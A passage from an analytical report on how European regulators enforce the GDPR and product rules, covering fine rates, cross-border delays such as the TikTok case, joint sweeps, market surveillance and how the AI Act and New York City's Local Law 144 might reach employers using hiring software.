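noyb's 1.3% figure is based only on cases that reached an authority, so it leaves out breaches that nobody noticed and isn't a detection rate. Those cases also include complaints about organisations that did nothing wrong. The Slovak authority set aside 352 submissions as unfounded in 2025, often because people wrongly believed that an organisation always needs their consent.

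The numerator is also too narrow, because it counts only fines, and authorities often respond to a breach with something milder. In 2025, Norway's authority found that six websites had unlawfully passed on visitors' data through tracking pixels, small pieces of code that report what a visitor does. It fined one of them €22,000 and reprimanded the other five, so a count of fines would include only one of the six detected cases.

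Fines per case can fall while the detection rate rises. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 firms with hiring software break the rules, applicants file 50 complaints, and officials confirm 20 breaches and fine two firms. Fines per case are 4%, and the detection rate is 20 out of 4,000, or 0.5%. If a newspaper story about hiring software then doubles complaints to 100, and officials confirm 40 breaches but still fine two firms, fines per case fall to 2% and the detection rate rises to 1%.

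Something similar seems to have happened in Spain. noyb counts 378 fines and 15,128 complaints for 2022, a ratio of 2.5%. The accounting firm BDO, using the Spanish authority's annual report, gives 281 fines and 18,855 complaints for 2024 (1.5%), and 325 fines and 30,931 complaints for 2025 (1.1%). The ratio fell in 2025 although the number of fines rose, but many of that year's complaints are too recent to have been resolved.

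In Slovakia, by contrast, the ratio of fines to submissions rose. The authority reports the outcome of 1,254 submissions in 2025 and issued 542 fines, or about 43 per 100 submissions, compared with fewer than seven in noyb's period. This doesn't show that officials became stricter, because the ratio also depends on how easy violations are to prove. A tip that points to an unredacted contract includes the evidence, while a tip that a company ignores its managers' duty of oversight does not.

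noyb's figure is more useful as a measure of what happens after someone complains. On average, a complaint costs an organisation money about once in 77 cases. For a firm weighing its risks, this reduces the expected penalty even further, since the formula's F was the fine and most detected breaches don't lead to one.

noyb also compares Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with 3.7 million speeding tickets. A speed camera records the offence, the evidence and the number plate at once, so the comparison tells more about automatic detection than about the authority's zeal. It does make clear how much p depends on the kind of breach.

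### Short of staff or unwilling to fine

noyb blames the low rate on what it calls "a lack of political willpower". It points out that some authorities' budgets grew by up to 130% between 2020 and 2024. The Dutch budget rose by 62% without a significant increase in fines, and in 2023 the authority spent almost €37 million and imposed fines of €1.98 million.

The authorities say they lack the resources to do more. PPC Land reports that most of them told the EDPB in 2023 that they were short of staff, technology and money. The AEPD writes that it asked for more resources to handle the surge in complaints and its new duties, and regrets that it did not get the answers it needed.

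noyb's comparison of budgets with fine revenue is its weakest argument. An authority that persuades a thousand schools to take down cameras brings in no fines by it. One case can also turn the balance upside down. The Dutch authority later fined a company €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States, which would pay for almost eight years of its 2023 budget.

The number of fines is a better test, and here noyb has a point. Italy's authority has fewer staff than the Dutch one and receives more than twice as many complaints, yet in 2025 it issued 190 fines and the Dutch authority issued four. France's authority has more staff than Spain's and receives fewer complaints, but issued about a quarter as many fines. Staff shortages cannot explain differences of this size, although they may well explain why complaints take so long everywhere.

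Some authorities may fine rarely because they prefer prevention. The Czech authority, ÚOOÚ, argues in its report for 2024 that a fine deters the offender but does not undo the harm, and that leaked data is hard or impossible to trace. It prefers to find weaknesses before anything leaks. A year later ÚOOÚ counted seminars among its most important activities, and the one on cameras in schools drew the most interest. The Czech Republic issued five fines in 2025, totalling €141,000. Of that, €131,000 came from one fine on an estate agency that had given a third party access to its client database for unsolicited marketing. It is hard to know whether the seminars worked better than fines would have, because nobody counts the breaches that a seminar prevents.

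Some authorities cannot impose fines themselves. In Denmark, the authority proposes a fine and a court decides. The Danish authority's case against the furniture company ILVA, for keeping customers' data too long, ran from 2018 to 2025. A district court set the fine at about €13,300, based on the company's own turnover. After consulting the EU's Court of Justice, the High Court based the fine on the whole corporate group's turnover and raised it to about €200,700, the level the authority had first proposed. An authority has good reason to bring few cases when one can take seven years and involve three courts.

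Courts can also overturn the fines that willing authorities impose. According to noyb's figures, Luxembourg imposed about €746 million in fines from 2018 to 2023, an average of €124.4 million a year. Almost all of that was a single fine on Amazon. CMS reports that a Luxembourg court set this fine aside in March 2026 and sent the case back to the authority.

noyb is a party to the dispute, and by its own count its complaints and lawsuits led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines up to 2023. That record supports its claim that authorities act when someone pushes them. It also means that almost 40% of the money depended on one small organisation with good lawyers, which picks large platforms as its targets. No comparable group is likely to spend years on a haulage company.

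When there are many small deployers, staff numbers limit how many cases an authority can handle, and policy and national law determine the outcome of those cases. More money alone would probably not make the Dutch authority issue fines as often as the Italian one.

### Whether one firm's fine changes another's behaviour

A low chance of being fined matters less if firms pay attention to other firms' fines. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% of those who answered thought that a fine on their own company would move its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% thought that a fine on another organisation would do the same. The small difference is encouraging for regulators, who can fine only a few firms.

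The survey is weak evidence about small firms, however. It records what professionals expect their bosses to do, and a compliance officer whose advice is ignored has a reason to want stricter fines, which noyb also campaigns for. Most importantly, a company that employs a data protection professional already has someone who reads about fines, whereas the person who runs the payroll at the haulage company would hear of them only by chance.

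Most fines never become news. CMS recorded 440 more fines with complete information in its 2026 edition than a year earlier, while the EDPB counts 2,161 for 2025. The public probably hears of about one fine in five, although the periods differ by two months and some of CMS's additions may be older cases. In some countries publishing a decision counts as a penalty in itself, so authorities there cannot simply publish everything. Spain has led CMS's ranking of published fines for seven years running, although Slovakia and Germany issued more fines in 2025. Newspapers mostly report fines against companies like Meta and TikTok, and a bar owner is unlikely to draw conclusions about her own camera from those.

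Spain offers a rough check on whether fines deter, because its data protection authority has published many small fines for years, often over cameras. Video surveillance was still among the fields with the most open cases there in 2025. Either the fines have done little to deter bar owners and neighbours, or the number of cameras has grown faster than awareness of the fines. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of all cameras, lawful and unlawful. A convincing study would follow similar firms before and after a fine in their own trade and town, and compare them with firms that had not heard of it.

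## Cross-border cases and their delays

A fine deters less when it comes years after the violation, and the biggest GDPR cases are known to be slow. Most of them cross borders, so a lead authority handles them under the one-stop shop.

The haulage company would seldom go through this procedure. If a firm has one office and its applicants live nearby, its national authority handles any complaint alone. Software vendors often sell across borders, but the AI Act sets up a different system for them.

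### From complaint to final decision

The lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main establishment, which is usually its central administration or the office that decides how to use personal data. Authorities in other countries where the case affects people are called *concerned* authorities. A case runs as follows:

1. Somebody complains to an authority, or an authority opens an investigation itself.
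2. The authorities work out which of them leads. The lead authority investigates and shares what it finds.
3. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the concerned authorities, which have four weeks to object with reasons.
4. If nobody objects, the lead authority adopts the decision. If somebody does, it can revise the draft, which gives the others two more weeks to object.
5. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the EDPB settles the dispute with a *binding decision*, which the lead authority must follow.

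Two-thirds of the cross-border complaints that the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has led since 2018 reached it through another country's authority. In one ordinary case, a person trying to register with the Irish company Cubic Telecom asked for a copy of their data, and a support worker misread the request and deleted much of the data. The person complained to the authority in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which passed the complaint to the DPC. The DPC reprimanded the company in July 2025.

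Deciding who leads takes work too. The authorities ran 1,173 procedures in 2025 to identify the lead and concerned authorities, according to the EDPB.

### TikTok's transfers to China

Ireland's authority opened an inquiry into TikTok's data transfers to China on 14 September 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal and continued stay on TikTok*. Staff of TikTok's parent group, ByteDance, could open European users' data from China, although TikTok stored it in Singapore and the United States. The GDPR treats such remote access as a transfer, which is allowed only if the data keeps protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

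The other authorities agreed with Ireland's draft, and Ireland adopted the decision on 30 April 2025, three years and seven months after opening the inquiry. It found that TikTok had failed to verify and demonstrate equivalent protection and had not properly informed its users. It fined the company €530 million and ordered it to stop the transfers unless it complied within six months.

The Irish investigation, including its exchanges with TikTok, took up most of that time. Formal consultation accounted for little of it, because the other regulators had only four weeks to object and no dispute went to the EDPB.

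The inquiry also relied on what TikTok told officials. The company said it kept no European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025, after the draft had gone to the other authorities, TikTok reported finding some there. Ireland's authority opened a second inquiry that July and inspected TikTok's offices in November.

TikTok appealed. An appeal automatically suspends the duty to pay a fine but not the other orders, as the Irish High Court noted in *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025). TikTok therefore asked the court to suspend those too, arguing that it would otherwise have to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars. The court agreed in November 2025, on condition that TikTok gave its users more information and helped bring the appeal to a quick hearing. The authority challenged this, but the Supreme Court let the transfers continue,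 as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported on 30 April 2026, a year after the authority's original decision.

In June 2026 the High Court upheld the finding against TikTok and the fine, but told the authority to reconsider the ban on transfers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). By then, four years and nine months after the inquiry opened, no order had stopped a transfer.

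Other companies also go to court. Ireland's authority fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024. Two years later the courts were still dealing with preliminary issues, such as whether a judge may consider evidence the authority never saw (The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026) reports the latest step). In November 2026 Google challenged a €403 million fine over location data (O'Loughlin, *Google launches challenge to €403m data protection fine in High Court*, 2026).

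Ireland's authority cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it. In 2025 it collected only one fine, €125,000 from a Dublin education body that had not contested it in court. Without interest on the fine, a company that earns 5% a year on its money cuts the fine's cost by about a fifth if it pays five years late. Delay therefore lowers F in the deterrence formula, even if the company eventually loses.

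### How many cases are waiting

The EDPB counted 414 new cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 in 2024, according to *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The authorities started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures that year, up from 982 the year before. Of these, 572 were final decisions.

The figures cover one year's activity and do not include the number of open cases or their age. The difference of 727 is therefore not a count of waiting cases, and the excess of decisions over new cases does not show that the backlog is shrinking. The statistics also count a final decision as a kind of procedure, so one case can apparently involve several procedures.

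Ireland's data protection authority has a growing queue of cross-border complaints. By the end of 2025 it had handled 1,927 as lead authority since the GDPR took effect and closed 1,519, which left 408 open. It received 315 during the year and closed 208, so the queue grew by 107, or more than a third. This happened even though the authority closed 43% more complaints than in 2024. At the 2025 pace, it would need almost two years to clear the queue even if it received no new complaints.

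The authority also had 53 formal cross-border inquiries open and had issued seven final decisions in cross-border cases that year. At that rate, finishing the open inquiries would take more than seven years. The pace may improve, because the authority sent out 88 provisional decisions in cross-border cases in 2025.

Some cases have been open for years. In 2018 someone asked Meta for data that its automated download tools left out, and Meta refused. Ireland's authority issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged the draft in court that December.

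Consulting other countries cannot be the only cause of delay, because some purely domestic cases are even slower. In October 2019 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. Investigators finished their reports in March 2021, but the authority did not send its draft decision to the health service until December 2025. That gap of four years and nine months was longer than the whole TikTok inquiry.

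noyb has tracked its own complaints across Europe. In May 2023 it had filed more than 800 cases and 85.9% of them had no decision, according to noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR*. More than 58% had been waiting for over 18 months. Authorities had made a legal finding in only 3.9%, while the parties had settled or withdrawn about 6%. These figures are now three and a half years old, and noyb often picks hard cases against large companies, so ordinary complaints probably move faster.

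noyb also points to Meta's €1.2 billion fine for data transfers, the result of a dispute that took more than ten years to reach a first decision. About half of that time passed before the GDPR applied.

A rough estimate from this evidence is that a complaint ending in a settlement takes one to two years, and a contested inquiry into a large company takes three to seven, before any appeal. Authorities can get quicker results without a formal decision. After a television programme reported in September 2025 that a company was selling people's precise phone locations, Ireland's authority identified the company and persuaded it to suspend its use of Irish users' location data before the end of the year.

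### Two years without a binding decision

The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025. It says there were none in 2025 because authorities increasingly agree and now settle their differences earlier.

In 2023 The Irish Times reported that a study by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found that the EDPB had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide cases over five years and demanded tougher action. The group also found that Ireland's authority used "amicable resolution" to close 83% of the cross-border complaints it received. noyb accused authorities of closing cases or negotiating with companies to avoid making a decision.

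A settlement gives other authorities little to object to. Of the 208 cross-border complaints that Ireland's authority closed in 2025, 163 (78%) ended in a settlement, nearly the same share as in the critics' study. Six of its seven cross-border final decisions concerned individual complaints, and only the TikTok decision came from a large-scale inquiry. With so few contested decisions, the EDPB would have had few disputes to resolve even if the authorities disagreed as often as before.

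Some evidence also supports the EDPB's view. In a case about Microsoft's handling of a request for personal data, a concerned authority objected to Ireland's draft. Ireland's authority revised the draft, and all the others accepted the new version.

In December 2022 the EDPB ordered Ireland's authority to carry out new investigations into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Irish authority sued, arguing that the EDPB could not tell it what to investigate, and lost in January 2025.

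Authorities also have a practical reason to compromise, because companies challenge binding decisions in the EU courts. WhatsApp challenged a 2021 decision, and in February 2026 the Court of Justice was still ruling on whether the lower court was right to declare the challenge inadmissible. Seven other challenges, brought by Meta's companies and TikTok against decisions from 2022 and 2023, were still open when the EDPB published its report.

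The authorities probably agree more often than they did in 2022, but they also have less to disagree about. A better test of agreement would be a year in which Ireland's authority issued ten contested decisions against large platforms and none went to the EDPB.

### Deadlines from April 2027

EU lawmakers responded to the delays with a separate regulation on procedure in cross-border GDPR cases. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. The main deadlines below come from the text the Council of the EU adopted.

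| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| First authority passes the complaint to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks |
| Presumed lead authority confirms its role or asks the EDPB to decide | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends the others a summary of the key issues | 3 months after confirming its role |
| Lead authority sends a draft decision | 15 months after confirming its role; 12 in simple cases; up to 27 in complex ones |
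| Lead authority revises the draft or refers the dispute to the EDPB | 3 months after the period for objections |
| Lead authority adopts the decision if nobody objects | 1 month after the period for objections |

If no authority objects, an ordinary complaint should therefore take about 20 months and a complex one up to 32. If the time limit had started running when the TikTok inquiry opened, Ireland's draft would have been due by December 2023, even with the full extension. The final decision came 16 months after that date.

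The regulation also moves arguments about scope to the start of a case. The other authorities comment on the summary of key issues, and if they cannot agree with the lead authority on what to investigate after a complaint, the EDPB makes an urgent decision. After that, they can object to the scope of the lead authority's draft decision only in exceptional circumstances. This could prevent disputes like the one over Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in which the authorities argued about scope after the investigation had ended.

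A decision remains valid if the lead authority misses a deadline, but a complainant can cite the delay in court when arguing that the authority has failed to handle the complaint. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that has already warned of a need to act may take temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months.

The new deadlines apply only to investigations that authorities open on their own initiative, and complaints that people file, after 2 April 2027, so Ireland's 408 open complaints get no deadline. The law firm Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* points out that the regulation does not cover purely domestic cases. The regulation also does not speed up the courts or provide more staff, and Estonia warned in a statement to the Council of the EU that the new rules could complicate proceedings.

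The regulation will at least make delays easier to measure, because the EDPB will have to publish how many cases authorities open and close each year and how long the closed cases took on average.

### One hiring tool in 20 countries

Suppose that in 2028 a Danish vendor sells CV software covered by the high-risk rules to employers in 20 EU countries, and the software marks women down. The AI Act doesn't assign a lead authority to such a case. Except for AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, any national market surveillance authority can examine a product available in its country, wherever the vendor is based. A rejected applicant in Lisbon can complain to the Portuguese authority, which can open a case without waiting for the Danish authority.

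If the Portuguese authority finds a breach that reaches beyond Portugal, Article 79 of the Act requires it to tell the Commission and the other member states what it has found and what it has ordered the vendor to do. The vendor must then correct the software throughout the EU.

If the vendor misses its deadline of up to 15 working days, the Portuguese authority restricts or bans the software in Portugal and sends the other authorities its evidence and the vendor's arguments. If three months pass without an objection, those authorities must take suitable measures in their own markets without undue delay.

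If another country or the Commission objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether the ban is justified. If it is, every member state must act against the software. Otherwise, Portugal must lift the ban.

On paper, the case could go from the first order to an EU-wide measure in four to seven months. Unlike under the GDPR, one slow authority cannot hold it up, because the Portuguese authority can impose its ban before the others agree. The Commission settles disputes and must do so by a fixed date.

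However, these deadlines start only once the Portuguese authority has finished its evaluation, and the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation itself. In the TikTok case, the investigation took most of the time. Here, officials in Lisbon would have to examine software whose documents and engineers are in Denmark. If the vendor stalled, they could ask their Danish counterparts for help, but the Danish authority might then face requests from many countries, much as Ireland's does now.

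Without a lead authority, cases could also face delays that the GDPR avoids. Each of the 20 authorities may leave the software to the others, since an evaluation is expensive and a successful one benefits them all. Under the GDPR, one authority knows that the case is its responsibility. Alternatively, five authorities might examine the same software at once, send the vendor five sets of questions and disagree about whether an update was large enough to end the software's exemption as an older product. Article 74 allows authorities to propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in several countries, with coordination from the AI Office, but they are not required to do so.

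A measure can be enforced across the whole EU only if every member state has an authority able to apply it, and many were late in naming theirs. A vendor could also challenge the bans in several national courts, which might reach different conclusions.

None of this helps with employers who misuse software that works properly, because there is no faulty product to ban. A retail chain that lets the software reject applicants without human review in all 20 countries would have a single lead authority for its GDPR breaches but could face 20 separate investigations under the AI Act.

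## Planned inspections: data protection sweeps and product safety checks

Most data protection cases start with complaints, tips or breach notifications, which are unlikely to lead an official to the haulage company. A planned inspection could, because the authority chooses whom to check. Handling complaints leaves data protection authorities little time for such inspections, but they do run joint sweeps, and product safety authorities routinely check goods in shops and online.

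### The erasure sweep of 2025

The EDPB set up a scheme for joint sweeps in October 2020. National authorities have since used it to examine public bodies' use of cloud services, data protection officers and people's right to see their data. In 2025 they examined the right to erasure, which lets people require an organisation to delete their data, for instance when it no longer needs the data, unless an exception such as a legal duty to keep records applies.

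EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes a sweep by 32 authorities. They agreed on a questionnaire, translated it into 20 languages and each decided which organisations to send it to. Denmark's authority chose online casinos, while those in Estonia and Greece chose shops with loyalty programmes. Nine authorities ran formal investigations, and the other 23 began by gathering facts.

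The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and got 764 answers, or about 24 per authority. The nine that ran formal investigations each questioned three to nine organisations, all of which answered. Most fact-finding authorities got answers from at least 60% of the organisations they wrote to. But Bulgaria and Poland each wrote to thousands, and four of the five authorities that contacted the most organisations had response rates between 0.6% and 14%.

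No authority combined the two methods by sending a compulsory questionnaire to many organisations. Market surveillance authorities could try this under the AI Act, because Article 26 obliges deployers to cooperate with them. The haulage company would then have to say whether it uses software to rank applicants, and if it didn't reply, the authority would have a reason to visit.

Few small organisations took part in 2025. Public bodies sent 431 of the answers and private organisations sent 325. More than half of the private organisations were large companies. Only 16%, about 52 across Europe, were small enterprises, which the EU defines as firms with 10 to 49 employees. About 26 more were even smaller.

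Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it high. Seventeen reported organisations whose procedure for deletion requests was missing, incomplete or out of date, and 13 reported organisations that told people too little about their right to have data deleted. One organisation believed that the law didn't cover emails. Others thought they had deleted a customer's data when they had only closed the account. Small organisations that receive hardly any requests usually had no procedure.

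Most of the organisations had received no deletion requests in two years. Customers did make requests, but job applicants and employees seemed more hesitant, which is another reason to expect few complaints about hiring software.

The EDPB lists no fine, reprimand or order from the sweep, although some investigations were still open when the authorities reported in September 2025. The erasure fines it mentions predate the sweep. Finland's authority fined a parking company €75,000, which a court cut to €70,000, and the Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring deletion requests. After the sweep, 17 authorities planned guidance, training or other awareness work. Hungary and Luxembourg were considering formal investigations, and some German authorities were considering action against organisations that had not replied.

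The nine formal investigations covered three to nine organisations each, or 81 at most. If Europe has 30 million organisations, that is about one in 370,000. The sweep was too small to catch many offenders, and it mainly produced information about how organisations behave.

### Why the answers look better than the truth

That information is probably too favourable, first because organisations that break the rules seem less likely to have answered. Authorities suggested that some organisations didn't answer because they lacked staff, had no procedure for deletion requests or feared an investigation, all of which are more common in organisations that break the rules. Other suggested reasons were harmless, such as summer holidays and outdated addresses.

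The size of the error depends on how different the silent organisations are. Suppose that 20% of those that answered had no deletion procedure, but 60% of those that did not answer had none. With a response rate of 9.6%, the true share would be

0.096 × 20% + 0.904 × 60% ≈ 56%

which is nearly three times what the answers showed. The percentages are invented, but with so many silent organisations, the answers alone cannot rule out a gap like this.

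The organisations that did answer knew the authorities would read their replies. A firm can write a procedure in the week before it returns the form, and a manager can describe it without knowing whether colleagues follow it. Some authorities asked for internal documents to compare with the answers, and others relied on the answers alone. Some organisations could not say how many deletion requests they had refused.

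Authorities also tended to choose large organisations. Nineteen included organisations that hold data on more than a million people. Larger organisations generally had better procedures.

Authorities in Finland, Latvia, Bulgaria and Malta let organisations answer anonymously, which should make the answers more honest. Anonymity did little for the response rate, since at least two of the four heard back from few of the organisations they contacted. Officials also can't follow up an anonymous admission, so a sweep that promises anonymity can estimate how common a breach is but cannot add to the detection rate.

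### The transparency sweep of 2026

The next joint sweep began on 19 March 2026 with 25 authorities, according to ICS's *EDPB launches its CEF action for 2026 on transparency and information obligations* (2026). It covers Articles 12 to 14 of the GDPR, which set out what organisations must tell people about how their data is used. It again mixes formal investigations with fact-finding, and the authorities planned to compare results later in the year before the joint report (Digital Watch, *EU watchdogs launch GDPR transparency sweep*). The erasure report came out in the February after its sweep, so this one will probably come out in early 2027.

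This is the most relevant sweep so far for hiring software, because the duty to tell people about the use of their data is similar to the AI Act's duty to tell applicants about a high-risk system. Officials can read many privacy notices online, so they don't depend on firms to reply. But they can't tell that a notice omits hiring software unless they know from another source, such as the vendor's customer list, that the firm uses it.

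### Product checks

The Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which also covers AI systems, has applied to ordinary goods since July 2021. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, the most recent year with figures, up from 82 in 2023. In an EU of about 450 million people, that is about 46,000 products a year, roughly 13 times the number of investigations that data protection authorities open on their own initiative.

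A product check can be as brief as reading a label, so the two figures don't measure the same amount of work. One check can also protect far more people, because a toy that fails in one shop would fail in every shop that sells it.

It is harder to establish how many inspectors carry out these checks. The European Commission's *Market surveillance* scoreboard compares countries by investigations and breaches found, but does not give staff numbers. Its growth rates since 2019 should also be read with caution, because the Commission thinks some countries under-reported their investigations in the early years.

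Goods imported into the EU are the closest parallel to diffuse deployers, because they arrive in billions of small parcels. Customs officers checked 203 of every million imports for compliance with product rules in 2022, 124 in 2023 and 82 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of low-value parcels rose from 1.4 billion to 4.6 billion a year. If those parcels make up nearly all imports, officers carried out about 280,000 checks in 2022 and 380,000 in 2024, an increase of a third, while the chance that they would check any given parcel fell by 60%. The number of organisations using AI is also growing quickly, so *i* could fall even if an AI authority added inspectors every year.

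In its 2026 report on the single market, the Commission called market surveillance "insufficient" and criticised uneven national performance and poor cooperation with customs. It had not yet evaluated the 2019 regulation and planned to do so in the last quarter of 2026, after the date it had set for proposing a replacement. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, evaluated the regulation in April 2026 and concluded that the rules are sound and the problem is enforcement.

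A draft of the replacement would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). Depending on its design, the fee could give authorities an income that grows with the market they supervise. Data protection authorities have no such income, and the AI Act does not create one for market surveillance authorities.

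Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, says that national authorities concentrate on consumer goods, and it wants an EU authority to check products made for businesses. It has an interest in making this case, because its members would benefit if officials caught less careful competitors. If Orgalim is right, hiring software is among the products that national authorities neglect, since only organisations buy it.

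### What officials find when they check products

Product safety officials find many breaches when they carry out checks. The first three rows of the table come from Ashton, and the last from The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026).

| Check | What officials examined | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint import checks, April to June 2025 | Toys and small electronic devices sold on four large marketplaces | 55% |
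| Laboratory tests in the same campaign | Products that went to a laboratory | 84% dangerous |
| Online sweep, 2025 | Whether listings gave the required manufacturer and safety information | 48% |
| Online sweep, 2026 | Nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces | 42% |

The two online sweeps covered different products, so the lower figure for 2026 does not show that sellers improved. The marketplaces did improve. In 2026, 91% had registered with Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, up from 53% a year earlier, and all had named a contact point for consumers, up from 64%. Officials can write to 35 marketplaces and check the next year whether each has acted. Sellers are far more numerous, and some return. In the 2025 sweep, officials saw products reappear in six cases after a very large platform had removed them.

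Safety Gate also gives some idea of how well national authorities act on each other's findings. The AI Act will expect them to do this when one country bans a system. Authorities sent 4,671 alerts in 2025 and reported 5,794 follow-up actions (Mazzantini, 2026, *EU report on product safety in the single market*). That is little more than one action per alert in a network of some 30 countries. Many dangerous products probably reach only a few countries, so the low ratio doesn't prove neglect, but it gives little reason to expect a Portuguese ban on CV software to lead to 20 national bans.

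### Why targeted checks overstate failure

The 2025 import campaign covered goods with a particular risk of non-compliance, so the table doesn't show that half of all toys break the law. The European Commission attributes the high share of failures in national checks to authorities getting better at choosing risky cases. The laboratory figure shows the same effect within a single campaign. A dangerous product is also a non-compliant one, so the 84% can't describe all the goods that officials checked and must describe a smaller group, probably those that already looked suspicious.

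The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule:

failure rate in the sample = failure rate in the market × (chance that officials pick a given rule-breaker ÷ chance that they pick any given organisation)

Suppose again that 4,000 of the 10,000 firms with hiring software break the rules. Complaints or earlier breaches make 1,000 firms stand out, and 800 of these break the rules, which leaves 3,200 rule-breakers among the other 9,000. The authority inspects 40 of the firms that stand out and 10 of the rest. If officials recognise every breach, they find about 36 rule-breakers, or 72% of the firms inspected, although only 40% of all the firms break the rules.

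Targeting multiplies both the failure rate and the detection rate by 1.8 here. Fifty random inspections would have found about 20 breaches. An authority that wants to catch offenders should therefore target its inspections, but it should expect the resulting statistics to overstate how common breaches are.

Random checks let a regulator estimate how many organisations break the rule, which it must know to calculate its detection rate. Fifty random inspections would put the share of rule-breakers at 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. Four hundred would narrow the margin to about five points, but at the French authority's pace of six inspections per person per year, they would occupy 67 people for a year. An AI authority could reasonably make a few dozen random checks a year and accept a rough estimate. It would detect perhaps 16 fewer breaches for every 50 inspections it moved from targeted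 to random selection.

### Scanning websites

Software can check far more organisations than inspectors can visit. The Commission's web crawler scanned over 1.6 million websites in 2025 and found more than 20,800 products that Safety Gate already listed, according to the toy fair Spielwarenmesse. National authorities can then ask for those offers to be removed. The crawler works from a list, so somebody has to discover each dangerous product first. A list of banned AI systems would allow a similar search for vendors that still sell them.

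Data protection authorities have a more hands-on tool, the free website auditing software that the EDPB released in 2024. An official uses it to record the cookies and trackers on a site, and can then compare the record with what the site tells its visitors. Norway's cases over tracking pixels concerned breaches of this type. The automated checks that Spain's authority is exploring could cover whole sectors.

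A scan of every website in a sector raises *i* in the detection formula almost to 1. Detection then depends on *v*, the chance of recognising the breach, which varies widely between duties.

| Subject of the check | What a scan can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice | The site has none | Whether the notice leaves out a tool that the firm uses |
| Chatbot label | The chat window opens without saying that it is AI | Whether a person is answering, in which case it needs no label |
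| Marking of synthetic images | A file carries a mark | Whether an unmarked image comes from a generator |
| Telling job applicants about AI | The advert and application form don't mention it | Whether applicants learn of it by email |
| Human oversight | Nothing | Whether anyone looks at the CVs the software ranks low |
| Keeping logs | Nothing | Whether the logs exist |

New York City's law on hiring software relies on a duty that outsiders can check, because employers must publish an audit summary.

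A scan could still help find deployers. Many vendors of hiring software host the application form themselves, so a crawler that followed the links on job adverts could list the employers that use each vendor. The haulage company would appear on the list if its vendor hosts the form. The list would not show whether the firm had switched the ranking on. A scan would also miss an employee who pastes CVs into a general chatbot, because this leaves no trace on the company's website.

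Scanning also produces false alarms, which make up a large share of the flagged sites when breaches are rare. Suppose 5% of 10,000 websites lack a required notice, and the scanner catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It correctly flags 475 sites and wrongly flags another 475. An official has to check all 950 and then write to the 475 real offenders. Like Slovakia's flood of tips about contracts, such a list can overwhelm an office, so an authority that scans a whole sector needs a way to handle the results that takes little staff time, such as an automatic warning letter and a second scan a month later.

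Software might eventually help authorities check human oversight too, if it had better data to analyze than a website. The CV software's logs may record when a manager opened each application and when she confirmed each rejection. An authority that demanded these logs from a vendor or its customers could have a program search them for managers who rejected 285 people within a few seconds. That would be strong evidence against the worst offenders. It would be little help in identifying managers who open every CV and follow the ranking anyway. It would also work only if the vendor had designed the software to record these steps.

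## New York City's law on hiring software

A website scan can show whether a firm has published a document, so a duty to publish should be easier to enforce than a duty to keep records. New York City has tried a duty to publish for hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law places duties on employers and employment agencies of any size, but not on vendors. It is the most direct test so far of AI rules on large numbers of ordinary deployers.

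### Three duties and a daily fine

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or ranks job applicants, or employees up for promotion. It applies to jobs based at an office in the city. An employer that uses such a tool must:

- make sure that an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year;
- publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date on which it began using the tool;
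- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects and divides it by the highest share for any group. In an example in DCWP's rules, the software selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the *impact ratio* for women is 0.47 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.98. The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race and sex.

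American employment lawyers treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study led from Cornell University, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. If the haulage company were in New York and used unaudited software for ten days to fill one job, it could owe $14,000. Failing to notify applicants is a further violation, but the law does not make clear whether each applicant counts separately. If each does, 300 applicants at $500 each would add $150,000.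 Fines of this size would worry a small firm that expected to be caught.

### Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies

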